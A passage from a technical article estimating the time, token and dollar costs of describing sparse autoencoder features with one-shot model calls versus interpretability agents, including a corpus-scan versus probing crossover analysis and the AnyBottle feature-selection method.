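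Time could also be a constraint. A one-shot call took 7.4 seconds and an InterpAgent run took 176 seconds, so describing the dictionary one feature at a time would take about 34 hours with one-shot calls and 33 days with InterpAgent. According to the instructions for Claude Code, one pass through DAFI's nine steps takes an estimated 8 to 10 minutes. At that rate, the first pass alone would take about 100 days for the whole dictionary. Researchers can run many features in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

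### When the corpus scan costs more

These figures exclude the cost of scanning a corpus for top-activating examples. The scan costs the same whether a researcher wants to describe one feature or all of them, because a single pass can record every feature in the dictionary.

Neuronpedia's scan for Gemma 2 2B covered 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or 4.72 million input positions. Divided among 16,384 features, the work comes to 288 positions each. A researcher who wanted to describe a single feature and had no published examples would have to process all 4.72 million.

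DAFI uses single-token probes instead of the corpus scan. The 255,994 initial probes, which all features can share, each consist of a start marker and one token, for a total of 511,988 positions. The follow-up probes averaged 82,742 positions per feature over 100 features. Describing a single feature therefore takes about 0.59 million positions on average, 87% fewer than the scan.

The follow-up probes make this approach more expensive as the number of features grows. For n features, the average total is

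511,988 + 82,742 × n

This equals the corpus scan's 4,718,592 positions when n is about 50.8, so probing takes fewer positions than the scan only for 50 features or fewer. For the 100 features that Liu and colleagues tested, probing took 86% more positions than the scan. For a whole dictionary of 16,384 features, it would take about 287 times as many.

The crossover point is uncertain because only five features, all in layer 18, needed follow-up probes. Each of these features used about 1.65 million positions on average, so three like them would make probing use more positions than the scan. If no feature in a set needed follow-up, only the shared initial probes would be run, and probing would use fewer positions than the scan regardless of the set's size.

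The crossover also depends on the size of the corpus. Parkhamchuk and Payne collected activations over 30 million tokens, and probing would be cheaper than a scan of that size for up to 356 features. A larger corpus also contains more natural examples of rare features, which short probes may not reveal.

For an agent, choosing between scanning and probing probably has little effect on total compute, because the input positions run through Gemma 2 2B, a small model, while DAFI also uses 758,000 tokens per feature on a much larger one. For a one-shot explanation of a few features, the scan could easily take most of the compute, since the call itself uses only 727 tokens.

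### Cheap labels for most features, agents for a few

One compromise is to describe every feature with a single call and run an agent only on those that need more work. EleutherAI suggested this in 2024, proposing to map the features with cheap methods and send an agent the cases where two methods disagreed.

At the prices above, describing 16,384 features and giving each a full detection test would cost about $31. Running Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent on 819 of them (5%) would add between $320 and $1,390. The total would be about a twentieth of the cost of running the agent on all of them.

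Choosing the right 5% is difficult because detection scores are an unreliable guide. A low score may be caused by the feature itself rather than its explanation, and an explanation can score high despite omitting something, as with the "so far" feature. An agent that worked only on low-scoring features would never correct such omissions.

Another option is to choose features by topic. InterpAgent's search component compares activations on different groups of prompts, and a language model then screens the candidates. For each of five language families, the search found between 571 and 3,394 candidates, and the screening kept between 6 and 30. Refining 30 features at InterpAgent's measured price would cost 18 cents. Screening could cost more, about 68 cents for 3,394 candidates if each check cost as much as a one-shot description.

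AnyBottle, which Stammer and colleagues published in October 2026, chooses features by their usefulness for a particular task. It skips the cheap labels and leaves the rest of the dictionary unnamed. The method first trains an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, on the network's activations. It then builds a simpler classifier that uses only a few SAE features, adding them one at a time:

1. Find the images on which the simple classifier's output differs most from the teacher's.
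2. Find the parts of those images that the teacher relied on but the simple classifier ignored.
3. Shortlist the features that are active there.
4. Add the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference, and train the simple classifier again.

The score in the last step is

s = ‖cᵀR‖ / (‖c‖ + ε)

where c lists the feature's activations across all the images, R is the part of the teacher's output that the chosen features don't yet account for, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Selection stops when the simple classifier is close enough to the teacher or has stopped improving.

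AnyBottle kept an average of 34 features from a dictionary of 8,192 for a task with ten easily distinguished classes, and 447 for classifying skin lesions. Naming features with the MAIA agent, at the prices Oikarinen and colleagues paid, would cost $22 to $39 for the smaller set, $290 to $520 for the larger set, and $5,300 to $9,500 for the whole dictionary.

Stammer and colleagues measured the benefit of selecting features. Across six image tasks, AnyBottle used an average of 145 features and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. Choosing features at random took 231 features and was 2.1 points less accurate than the teacher. They did not measure whether having an agent name the selected features helps, and they list checking MAIA's names as future work. The savings from naming fewer features are clear, but nobody has shown that the agent's names for them are better than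 names from a single model call.

Their experiments on text suggest that some of the selected features may not need an agent. In these experiments, they described features with a single model call and measured how well the descriptions predicted activations. With a trained teacher, the selected features scored higher than the larger set used by an ordinary classifier, at 0.47 against 0.33 on news articles and 0.53 against 0.45 on medical abstracts. With a weaker, untrained teacher, the selected features scored lower on news (0.09 against 0.16) but higher on medical abstracts (0.15 against 0.09). In three of the four comparisons, the features that mattered most for the task were also easier to describe in a single call.
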